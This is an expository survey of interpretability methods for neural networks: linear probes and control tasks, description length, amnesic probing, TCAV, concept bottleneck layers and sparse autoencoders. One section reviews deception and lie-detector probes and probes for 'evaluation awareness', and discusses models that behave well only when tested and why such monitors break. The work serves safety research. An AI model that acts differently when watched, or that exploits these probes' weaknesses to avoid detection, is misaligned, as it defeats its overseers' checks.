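The three probes have equivalent accuracy on the real tags. But the largest can memorise almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. It also often labelled "Systems" as a plural name in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", apparently because it combined the final *s* with signs that the word was part of a name. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

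Selectivity also showed a larger difference between trained and untrained layers than accuracy did. A linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word representations, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang argue that the identity of each word is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe there had to rely on something that ELMo had learned.

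Critics object that the control task is not a fair match for the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one tag in the control task, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. It was the worst probe in the study by selectivity, but a different test suggested the opposite. The researchers attribute the conflict to the assumption that activations cannot contain what the control task requires. That assumption is doubtful because the random tag depends only on the word, and the word can usually be identified from the activations.

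Researchers still use control tasks and can design them to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might score well by using position alone. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. At the layers they focus on, all 50 real probes beat their controls. The average margin in AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

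### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020) approach the same problem differently in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, sending a label to which the probe gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. A correct label takes about 0.15 bits if the probe gives it probability 0.9, and about 3.3 bits if the probe gives it 0.1.

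The receiver does not start with a trained probe, however, so the cost of the probe has to count too. In one version of the method, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without any probe. Both sides train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1 | activations in block *i* + 1),

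where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, *K* is the number of possible labels and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. If the activations present a property simply, the probe picks it up from a few examples and the later blocks are cheap. If the probe has to memorise thousands of separate words, it needs much more data and the code is longer.

Voita and Titov repeated the comparison of real and random tags with a large probe. At ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took 302 kilobits to transmit, compared with 173 for the real ones. Of the ten probe designs tested at that layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags had a shorter description length with all ten.

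The method also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. For part-of-speech tags at the first layer above the word representations, accuracy was 97.8% in trained ELMo and 95.7% when the layers above them had random weights. The codes were 192 and 294 kilobits long, respectively. But at the next layer, when the task was to decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing, a second version of the method produced a slightly shorter code for the random network (54.3 kilobits) than for the trained one (56.8).

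Neither control tasks nor description length helps with the two-input network. Its second hidden unit encodes *x*₂ so simply that a probe would learn it from a handful of examples, and the description length would be very small. Both methods help show that information is in the activations and easy to read there, but the model may still not use it.

### Removing the information

To test for use, a researcher can remove the property from the activations and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT:

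1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses from the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, remove its directions too, and repeat until a probe does no better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the altered activations on to the rest of the model and measure its performance.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the main experiment, they altered BERT's last layer and measured how often it output the right word for each position. The word was visible in the input, so BERT was right about 94% of the time before any removal.

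| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between words | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
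| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing information about broad parts of speech did far more damage than removing as many random directions, which is clear evidence that the model uses it. A probe can also read phrase boundaries, but the model does not need them, since removing them from the last layer helped slightly. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was almost as destructive.

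Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance to the model. They tested only six properties, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But their result for phrase boundaries shows that a model may not use a property even when a probe predicts it accurately.

A finding that the model does not use a property also applies only to the layer and task tested. When the word that BERT had to predict was hidden, removing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers. In the same setting, probes read broad parts of speech best towards the last layers, but removing that information harmed predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12. The layer where a probe does best is therefore a poor guide to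 where the model uses the information.

The errors a model makes after information is removed from its activations can also show what it used that information for. Without information about broad parts of speech, BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, while its accuracy on hidden nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences it predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of".

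Amnesic probing removes only what a linear probe can find, so a property may survive in a form that later layers can still use. Elazar and colleagues sometimes found that probes improved again at later layers. Correlated properties are a harder problem. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ always agree in the data for the two-input network, a researcher who tries to remove *x*₂ will remove the direction (1, 3). The output for the second row of the table then falls from 2 to 0, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network uses *x*₂.

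To test whether too much was removed, the study gives the property back to the model as an extra input, retrains the final step and checks whether the model recovers. That test would miss this error, because *x*₂ is a perfect substitute for *x*₁ as long as the two agree.

### Truth, deception and test awareness in large language models

The correlation problem is prominent in recent studies that apply probes to properties more important for safety. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that deception probes exceed 0.96 AUROC on clean benchmarks but are very fragile when the data change. Training the probes on text in a wider range of styles largely fixed this. On styles absent from training, the improved probes averaged 0.979 to 0.983 AUROC in models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. Kumar concludes that the fragility came from narrow training data, not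 from a basic limit of the probes.

The two-input network supports this diagnosis, since adding the two missing rows to the training data would fix its probe. It also shows why varying the style of the examples may not be enough. That stops a probe from relying on style, but the probe may still rely on something else that happened to accompany deception in every example.

It is also unclear what some of these probes detect. A model can deceive with true statements, or make false statements in character without deceiving anyone. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception on models playing "anti-factual" personas. It notes that some probes presented as deception detectors were in effect trained on examples of lying. All eight are linear and differ mainly in their training data. The largest training set contains 129,776 responses. One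 truth probe was trained on simple statements about cities and translations from Spanish, in positive and negated forms. The study attributes differences between the probes largely to how well their training data separate the intended concept from others that occur with it.

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) tries to improve transfer between datasets without collecting more varied data. It identifies the main directions along which a model's activations varied as the model took on different personas. Probes for deception and sycophancy that used only those directions transferred better than probes on the full activations. One possible reason is that a probe limited to fewer directions can pick up fewer accidental correlations.

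A model whose activations distinguish tests from ordinary use might behave well only when someone is checking. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) builds probes for this distinction by subtracting a model's average activations on deployment prompts from its average activations on test prompts. It does this for six datasets at each of the model's 80 layers, which gives 480 probes. It also compares the probes with random directions and with simple rules based on a prompt's length or special tokens. These are sensible baselines because test questions often look different from ordinary requests.

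*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrites the format of prompts and matches their lengths, so that a benchmark-like layout no longer identifies a test. It concludes that without this control, a probe may be responding to layout and may lead people to overestimate a model's awareness. The study covers only linear probes on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Judging by its title, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that format matters less in larger models, so the first paper's finding may not carry over to them. The second study measures the signal at each layer by how far the AUROC is from 0.5 in either direction. This can show that a layer carries some signal, but it counts a probe that ranks new tests and real uses backwards as much as one that ranks them correctly.

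*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports more positive results. In every model it examines, a linear probe can separate tests from ordinary use at some layers. A probe built from simple pairs of contrasting prompts also works on benchmarks that were not used to build it, so it is unlikely to be detecting a quirk of one dataset, though it may still be detecting a layout typical of benchmarks.

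The same study steered the model along the probe's direction and found test awareness "somewhat controllable". This is better evidence that the model uses the information than any accuracy score, but steering along (1, 3) in the two-input network would also have a partial effect, even though most of that direction is irrelevant. Other results are weaker, including the earlier case in which steering along an accurate probe's direction did not reliably change behaviour. To show that a specific direction matters, researchers would need to compare its effect with the effects of random directions of the same length and of directions for format and other likely correlates.

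### Which of the four claims a probe supports

Anyone with labelled examples can fit a probe, so it is easy to show that one can be attached to a model. A probe can also show that a property is decodable from the activations, if it beats random baselines and still works on data where the property is separated from its likely correlates. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) states that a probe "reports that information is decodable, not that the model uses it". A probe can supply the direction for a removal or steering experiment, but the evidence that the model uses the information then comes from the experiment.

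Probes are furthest from supporting completeness. A probe tests only for a property that someone thought to label, and it can miss even that. A model may be able to use information even when a linear probe for it does no better than guessing, so Elazar and colleagues' claim that it cannot is too strong for linear probes. Suppose a researcher probes the two-input network for whether *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ, using all four inputs equally often. The average activation is (0.5, 1.5) whether they differ or agree, so the difference between the averages is zero, and ordinary training finds no useful direction either. Yet *h*₁ and *h*₂ together determine the answer, and a later non-linear layer could compute it. A linear probe that finds no sign of deception is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

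## Concept layers placed on top of a frozen model

A probe can show that a concept is decodable from a model's activations, but not that the model's answer depends on it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), an early attempt to measure this dependence. TCAV leaves the model unchanged and can work with as few as 30 example pictures of a concept. Later researchers used the same vectors to build concept layers, which score a list of concepts from a frozen model's activations and pass only those scores to a new classifier.

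### Concept activation vectors

To test whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and random other pictures. A linear classifier learns to tell the two sets apart from their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures. The researcher then computes, for each picture *x* of a zebra,

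*S*(*x*) = ∇*s*(*a*) · *v*.

Here *a* is the picture's activation, *s*(*a*) is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from it, and ∇*s*(*a*) is the gradient of that score. If *S* is positive, moving the activation slightly in the direction of stripes would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which *S* is positive.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, will produce some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time, and accept a result only if the scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer, they rejected a high score for dots as a sign of zebras because it failed this test.

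They also tested TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely followed the results of this test. When 50 people looked at saliency maps of the same networks, they correctly judged whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

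In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, TCAV gave one type of aneurysm a high score for mild disease, though doctors associate it with a more severe grade. The network often graded mild cases too severely. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell it to give the aneurysms less weight, but TCAV had no way to do this.

TCAV also shares probes' problem with correlated concepts. The two-input network from the previous section outputs 2*h*₁ and ignores *h*₂. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ always agree in the examples, the vector for *x*₂ points along (1, 3). Scaled to length one, it gives *S* = 2/√10, or about 0.63, on every input. The TCAV score for *x*₂ is then 1, the highest possible, although the network does not use *x*₂. More counterexamples from the same data would give the same vector, so the significance test would not detect the error. Kim and colleagues saw the effect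 of a correlated concept in a real vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by their "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits.

### A new classifier that sees only concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) points out that even when a probe predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change the activations so as to alter that concept alone. The solution it proposes is to train the concepts into the model from the start. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a finished model instead and replace its last step:

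1. Keep the trained network up to one of its last layers. This part is the backbone *f*, and its weights stay frozen.
2. Find a vector *c*ᵢ for each concept in a list, as in TCAV, from 50 pairs of example images. The images need not come from the model's own training data.
3. Score each concept by projecting the activation onto its vector: scoreᵢ = *f*(*x*)·*c*ᵢ / ‖*c*ᵢ‖². Together these scores make up the concept projection π.
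4. Train a new classifier *h* to predict the answer from the scores alone. It is linear, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero.

The model CLIP represents images and text in a shared space, so researchers can compute a concept's vector from its name, without example images.

The original model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *f* is the backbone and *g* is the last step. The new model computes *h*(π(*f*(*x*))), where π produces concept scores and *h* turns them into an answer. An operator who deploys the new model can see from the weights of *h* exactly how the scores lead to an answer. Those weights don't explain the original model, which may reach the same answers in another way. The backbone is still as opaque as before, so nobody can read off why an image got a high score for "stripes".

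Yuksekgonul and colleagues claim that they can convert any network without sacrificing performance. Their results support this only in part.

| Task | Concepts | Original model | Concept layer | Concept layer plus residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 100 classes (accuracy) | 170 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| 200 bird species (accuracy) | 112 | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions, HAM10000 (AUROC) | 8 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
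| Skin lesions, ISIC (AUROC) | 8 | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The fall from 0.821 to 0.736 is too large to support Yuksekgonul and colleagues' claim that eight concepts match the original model on both sets of skin lesions. The residual in the last column is a second linear function that maps the activations directly to the answer, to make up for what the concepts miss. It recovers most of the accuracy, but because it bypasses the concepts, the concept weights no longer account for the whole decision. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the residual mostly corrects mistakes, but acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

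The concept layer allows the kind of correction the eye doctor wanted. In one experiment, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, but none of the test pictures of tables did. Setting the weight from "dog" to "table" to zero and scaling up the remaining weights raised average accuracy over ten such cases from 0.656 to 0.750. Retraining on pictures like those in the test gave 0.859. In a user study, 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers chose which concepts to remove without knowing what had gone wrong. They took an average of 34 seconds per case and raised accuracy from 0.620 to 0.719. Removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it slightly. These interventions are useful, but they show what the new model uses, not what the original used. Even for the new model, Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that a concept's weight may not equal its causal effect.

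### Why meaningless concepts also work

A concept layer's accuracy is weak evidence that its concepts match their labels. Suppose someone adds one to the film-review network, whose activations are *d* and *t* and whose output is 2*d*. They pick two directions at random, which give the scores *c*₁ = 3*d* + *t* and *c*₂ = *d* − 2*t*, and name them "praises the acting" and "mentions the director". Since 2*c*₁ + *c*₂ = 7*d*, a classifier that computes (4*c*₁ + 2*c*₂)/7 reproduces the network's output exactly. On review A, where *d* = 2 and *t* = 4, the scores are 10 and −6 and the output is 4, as before. The explanation would be that the review praised the acting and scored slightly lower for not mentioning the director, even though the names are arbitrary.

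Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that the same thing can happen in large networks. Suppose that a layer has *n* activations but that they only ever vary along *m* independent directions. Each activation vector is then *a* = *Uz*, where *z* is a list of *m* numbers and *U* is a fixed matrix. A random matrix *P* turns it into *K* meaningless concept scores, *c* = *PUz*. If *K* is at least *m*, then with probability one no information is lost, and

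*a* = *U*(*PU*)⁺*c*,

where (*PU*)⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a matrix that here undoes *PU*. The new classifier can rebuild the original activations and apply the original last step *g* to them.

Real activations probably lie near a curved surface. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a theorem that enough random projections approximately preserve the distances between points on such a surface. The number of projections needed grows in proportion to *m* but only with the logarithm of *n*, so a concept layer much smaller than the layer beneath it may still keep nearly all of its information. This argument assumes that the classifier is flexible enough to undo the projection, and a linear classifier may not be.

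Their experiments agree with the theory. On photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of a classifier with no concept layer, while the error in rebuilding the activations fell. Meaningful concepts from published methods did only marginally better than the same number of random ones. Reports of a concept layer's accuracy ought to include this random baseline.

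Researchers call the general problem information leakage. It occurs when concept scores carry information about the answer beyond the concepts themselves, and the classifier uses it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports a clear case in models that graded arthritis from X-rays using a single concept each, such as one clinical sign. Models trained to predict the concept and the grade together had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept, while models given the concept's true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The jointly trained models can only have done better because their concept scores carried other information about the X-ray.

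When the concept was trained first and then frozen, as in a post-hoc concept layer, the advantage mostly disappeared. A frozen score can't learn to encode the grade. But the random-projection result shows that freezing is not enough when there are many scores, because together they can carry most of the information in the activations.

### A test with known concepts

To test whether a concept layer detects the right concepts, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a set of artificial images of objects that each have a shape, a colour and a texture. The true concepts are therefore known, and so is the correct rule for assigning the 36 classes based on those concepts. The researchers trained several concept layers and passed their scores either to a trained classifier, which could learn any rule that worked, or to a fixed classifier that applied the correct rule.

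A projection onto concepts has been called faithful if it recovers the true concepts in the task's images. But a layer could detect every stripe correctly even if the model beneath it ignored stripes, so recovering the true concepts is different from matching the original model's computation. "Accurate" is a better term for such a projection.

| How the concept layer learned its concepts | Concepts correct on the task's images | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
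|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all have the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, several objects of which at least one has it | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of true labels flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
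| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would give about 3% accuracy. DINOv3 is another image model, and Grounding DINO is a detector that looks for objects named in text. The trained classifier was nearly perfect in every row, including the one where the correct rule barely beat chance, so its accuracy would not have revealed a problem with any of these layers.

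The share of concepts labelled correctly can mislead too. Grounding DINO's layer got 85% of them right but produced the right class only 4% of the time under the correct rule. Schmalwasser and colleagues observed that the detector struggled to find the concepts. The 85% is probably high because each object has only one colour, one shape and one texture, so a labeller that misses nearly everything still correctly marks most concepts as absent. The detector was trained on natural images, but the test images were plain shapes on a white background, so the 4% may overstate how badly it would do on photographs.

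Accurate concepts did not prevent leakage either. In the first row, where the concepts were perfect, the trained classifier still scored 0.56 on a measure of leakage. Someone who wants the decision to depend on the concepts therefore has to check both the projection and the classifier.

### Concepts learned from the wrong kind of image

The fall to 21% happened because the layer learned its concepts from abstract patterns, on which it was 98% correct, and then had to find them in pictures of objects. The backbone gives the two kinds of picture different activations even when both contain stripes, so a boundary that works for one may not work for the other. Many published concept layers similarly learn from a separate labelled collection.

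Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a check that needs no concept labels for the task. They train a simple classifier to tell the activations of the two sets of images apart, and convert its error rate ε into an estimated divergence of 2(1 − 2ε). The divergence ranges from 0, when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5), to 2, when it makes no mistakes. A theorem from earlier work shows that the concept error on the task is at most the sum of the error on the training images, half the divergence and two further terms. The researchers treat one of these terms as constant and the other as negligible.

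The bound is not very useful when the images differ a lot, because half of a divergence of 2 is 1, which already allows every concept to be wrong. The other term is negligible only if one projection can work well on both sets, and a shared definition of stripes does not guarantee that a linear projection can. The check is more useful as a warning, since the divergence correlated above 0.9 with the observed increase in the layers' error across pairs of image sets in Elements.

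The correlation was above 0.85 on bird photographs, but this may partly reflect how the researchers set up the test. They took examples with a concept from one collection and examples without it from the other. A concept classifier could do well in training by recognising the collection instead of the concept, and would later fail for that reason. The divergence also measures how easy the collections are to tell apart, so it would rise along with these failures.

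### Random and systematic label errors

Flipping a quarter of the labels did far less damage than using labels from an image model. An example helps to explain why. Suppose a labeller makes mistakes at random, marking "boat" on a quarter of the pictures without boats and missing a quarter of the real boats. The label still appears on 75% of pictures with boats and 25% of the others, so the presence of a boat remains the best predictor of the label. The layer learns less extreme scores but much the same dividing line. If the labeller instead marks "boat" whenever there is water, there may be no more mistakes than before, but water predicts the label perfectly, so the layer learns to detect water.

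Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a condition for this. Write *c̃* for the labeller's answer and *c*\* for the truth. Once training on the labeller's answers has finished, the gradient of the true error is proportional to the average of

(*c̃*(*x*) − *c*\*(*x*)) ⊗ *f*(*x*),

which multiplies each label error by each activation. If the average is zero, the layer is as good as one trained on true labels. This happens when there are no errors, or when the errors have no relation to the activations. Strictly, random flips do not meet the condition, because a present concept can only be wrongly marked absent and an absent one wrongly marked present. The errors therefore run against the truth. They do little harm because they leave the dividing line in place.

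One proposed check is to measure the size of the label errors and their correlation with the activations. On both Elements and bird photographs, errors from all three image models showed a statistically significant correlation with the activations, which is good evidence that the problem is not confined to artificial images. But the check requires the true labels, and people use a labelling model because they don't have them.

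The average correlation also ranked the three labellers badly. It was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, and Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that Grounding DINO is the preferred labeller by this criterion. Under the correct rule, the three scored 4%, 54% and 78%, which reverses the ranking. Correlation ignores the size of the errors, so it cannot measure on its own how much damage they do.

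### Taking the concepts from the model itself

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, offer the best defence of concept layers so far. The researchers, from MIT and the Politecnico di Milano, argue that a list of concepts drawn up in advance may not suit the task or the data. For skin lesions, language models had suggested concepts such as "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show. Their method takes its concepts from the trained model:

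1. A sparse autoencoder, which the next section explains, splits the backbone's activations into units that each respond to some pattern.
2. GPT-4.1 sees ten images that strongly activate a unit and ten that do not, and gives the pattern a name. It may not use the names of classes.
3. GPT-4.1 marks whether each named concept is present in up to about 1,000 images from the task's own dataset.
4. A new concept layer learns to predict those marks from the frozen activations, and a sparse linear classifier predicts the class from its scores.

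For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this produced 2,648 concepts at about 16 cents each, or a little over $400.

To limit leakage, De Santis and colleagues restrict how many concepts can matter to a decision. A concept's contribution is its score times its weight. For each image and class, they count the fewest concepts that together make up 95% of the total contribution, ignoring signs, then average these counts. They compare methods at the same average count. At five concepts, accuracy was as follows.

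| Task | Original model | De Santis and colleagues | Best rival concept layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

They also ran a baseline that replaced the concept names with random words. On birds, the real concepts did better than random words when three to five concepts contributed, but the advantage disappeared with ten or more, which the researchers attribute to leakage. An earlier method that used Grounding DINO did much worse on this test, reaching nearly the original accuracy with one or two random words per decision. This happened because it looked for each concept only in images of the classes it had assigned to that concept, so a label assigned to a single class was almost the same as the class itself.

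The new method deals with the problem of shifted images because its labels come from the task's own images. It reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, as De Santis and colleagues say, and random words still score far above chance.

It is less clear that the method avoids systematic label errors. On birds, the new layer predicted GPT-4.1's labels with an AUROC of 0.90, while a rival layer predicted its own labels with an AUROC of 0.62. But there are no true labels to compare with, and a layer can learn systematic errors just as easily as correct labels. In the Elements test, the layer that used DINOv3 was 85% correct when scored against its labeller's labels, but only 58% correct against the true ones. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that high scores do not show that the layer learned the intended concepts. They also found some odd skin-tone concepts for moles, probably because GPT-4.1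 over-interpreted the highlighting meant to show it where to look.

The new model is also only loosely tied to the original. De Santis and colleagues treat each name as a guess about what a unit does, and they train a new concept layer on GPT-4.1's annotations instead of using the units directly. This is sensible if the aim is a readable new model. In one misdiagnosed skin lesion, setting the score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" to zero corrected the answer, so the new model depended on that concept. But the experiment does not show that the original model did too. Testing that would require changing the matching activations in the original and checking whether its answer changes in the same way.

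Other recent methods also take their concepts from the backbone. *AnyBottle* (2026) adds concepts one at a time, each chosen to best explain where its predictions differ from those of an opaque classifier trained on the same backbone. It reports accuracy close to the opaque classifier's with fewer concepts than comparable methods, which should leave less room for rebuilding the activations. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) draws concepts from CLIP and uses a language model to discard those that describe shortcuts, such as the background of a picture. Discarding them may well produce a better classifier, but it makes the layer a worse explanation of the original model, because if that model relied on the background, the explanation would omit the concept its owner most needed to see.

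## Sparse autoencoders that split activations into features

De Santis and colleagues took their concepts from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each of a model's activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers call each direction a feature and hope it stands for one property of the input. Training an SAE takes no labelled examples, so it may find properties nobody thought to probe for.

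### Why single neurons are hard to read

One way to interpret a neural network is to study one neuron at a time. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is a single number. Researchers find the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and look for what those inputs have in common. In InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, researchers used this method to find a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They call such a neuron polysemantic because it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

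The superposition hypothesis holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a 2023 introduction for lay readers, describes two neurons that together represent five concepts. For instance, activations of 0.5 and 0 represent "dog", while 1 and 0.5 represent "apple". This works only if the concepts rarely occur together, because the network might treat "dog" plus "heart" as "apple".

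Large networks have room for many more features. Two random directions in *n* dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√*n* in size, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. That is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and about 0.02 in 2,304 dimensions, the size of the activations in Gemma-2-2B. A network of that size could store many thousands of features with only slight interference between any two, as long as few were active at once.

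A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two features, one along the direction (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the other two, the network represents features non-linearly or has no separate features.

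### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

SAEs build on decades of research into sparse coding, as Barez and colleagues note. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations. Let *x* be an activation made up of *n* numbers. The encoder turns it into a list of strengths *z*, one for each of *m* features:

*z* = *f*(*W*ᵉⁿᶜ*x* + *b*ᵉⁿᶜ).

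The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

*x̂* = *W*ᵈᵉᶜ*z* + *b*ᵈᵉᶜ.

Each column of *W*ᵈᵉᶜ is the direction of one feature, so *x̂* is a weighted sum of feature directions plus a fixed offset. The function *f* sets most strengths to zero, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. There are usually many more features than numbers in the activation, with *m* often 16 to 64 times as large as *n*. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

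*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths, which pushes the SAE to use few features. A larger λ gives a sparser description and a less accurate reconstruction.

Suppose two neurons carry three features: French text along (1, 0), cooking along (0, 1) and law along (0.6, 0.8). A legal document in French, with French at strength 1 and law at strength 2, produces the activation (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6). But a French recipe could produce the same activation, with French at strength 2.2 and cooking at strength 1.6.

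| Description | French | Cooking | Law | Rebuilt activation | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal document in French | 1 | 0 | 2 | (2.2, 1.6) | 3 |
| Recipe in French | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0 | (2.2, 1.6) | 3.8 |

Both descriptions use two features and rebuild the activation exactly. The loss is lower for the legal document description because its strengths have the smaller sum. If the text was really a recipe, the SAE's description would be wrong even though the reconstruction error would be zero. A real SAE has even more freedom because it learns the directions as well as the strengths. Researchers hope that, over millions of activations, only the true features will rebuild nearly all of them accurately and sparsely.

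Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each activation. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka SAEs arrange their features in a hierarchy.

### Labelling features automatically

An SAE returns directions without names. One of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained has 73,728 features, far too many for people to read, so researchers usually have a language model label them. Korznikov and colleagues followed a common procedure:

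1. Collect up to 15 passages of text on which the feature is strongest.
2. Ask GPT-4o-mini for a short description of what the passages have in common.
3. Give the description to a second copy of GPT-4o-mini, along with 50 passages that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 random passages that do not.
4. Ask it to predict which passages activate the feature. The interpretability score is the share it gets right, and guessing would give 0.5.

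Testing whether a label predicts activations is better than asking whether it sounds sensible, but random passages make the test easy. Suppose a feature responds only to termination clauses in contracts, and its label is "legal language". If one random passage in 50 is legal, the label will be right about all of the activating passages and 49 of every 50 random ones, for a score of 0.99. On a collection of contracts, it would be wrong about most passages, because they are legal language but not termination clauses.

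Short labels can also be ambiguous. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs, includes a feature from Qwen3-32B that another language model labelled "clamping", which could refer to a carpenter's tool, a step in surgery or a line of code that limits a number. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a commentator's overview from September 2026, describes a more serious case, in which researchers thought a feature meant "God", but on closer inspection it might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to apparently unrelated text.

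Even a label that correctly predicts every activation of a feature describes only the inputs that activate it. As with probes, this doesn't show how the model uses the feature.

### Early results on large models

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Features in small models represented things such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. Researchers soon applied the method to much larger models, including GPT-4. In 2024, Anthropic announced that it had identified millions of features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026).

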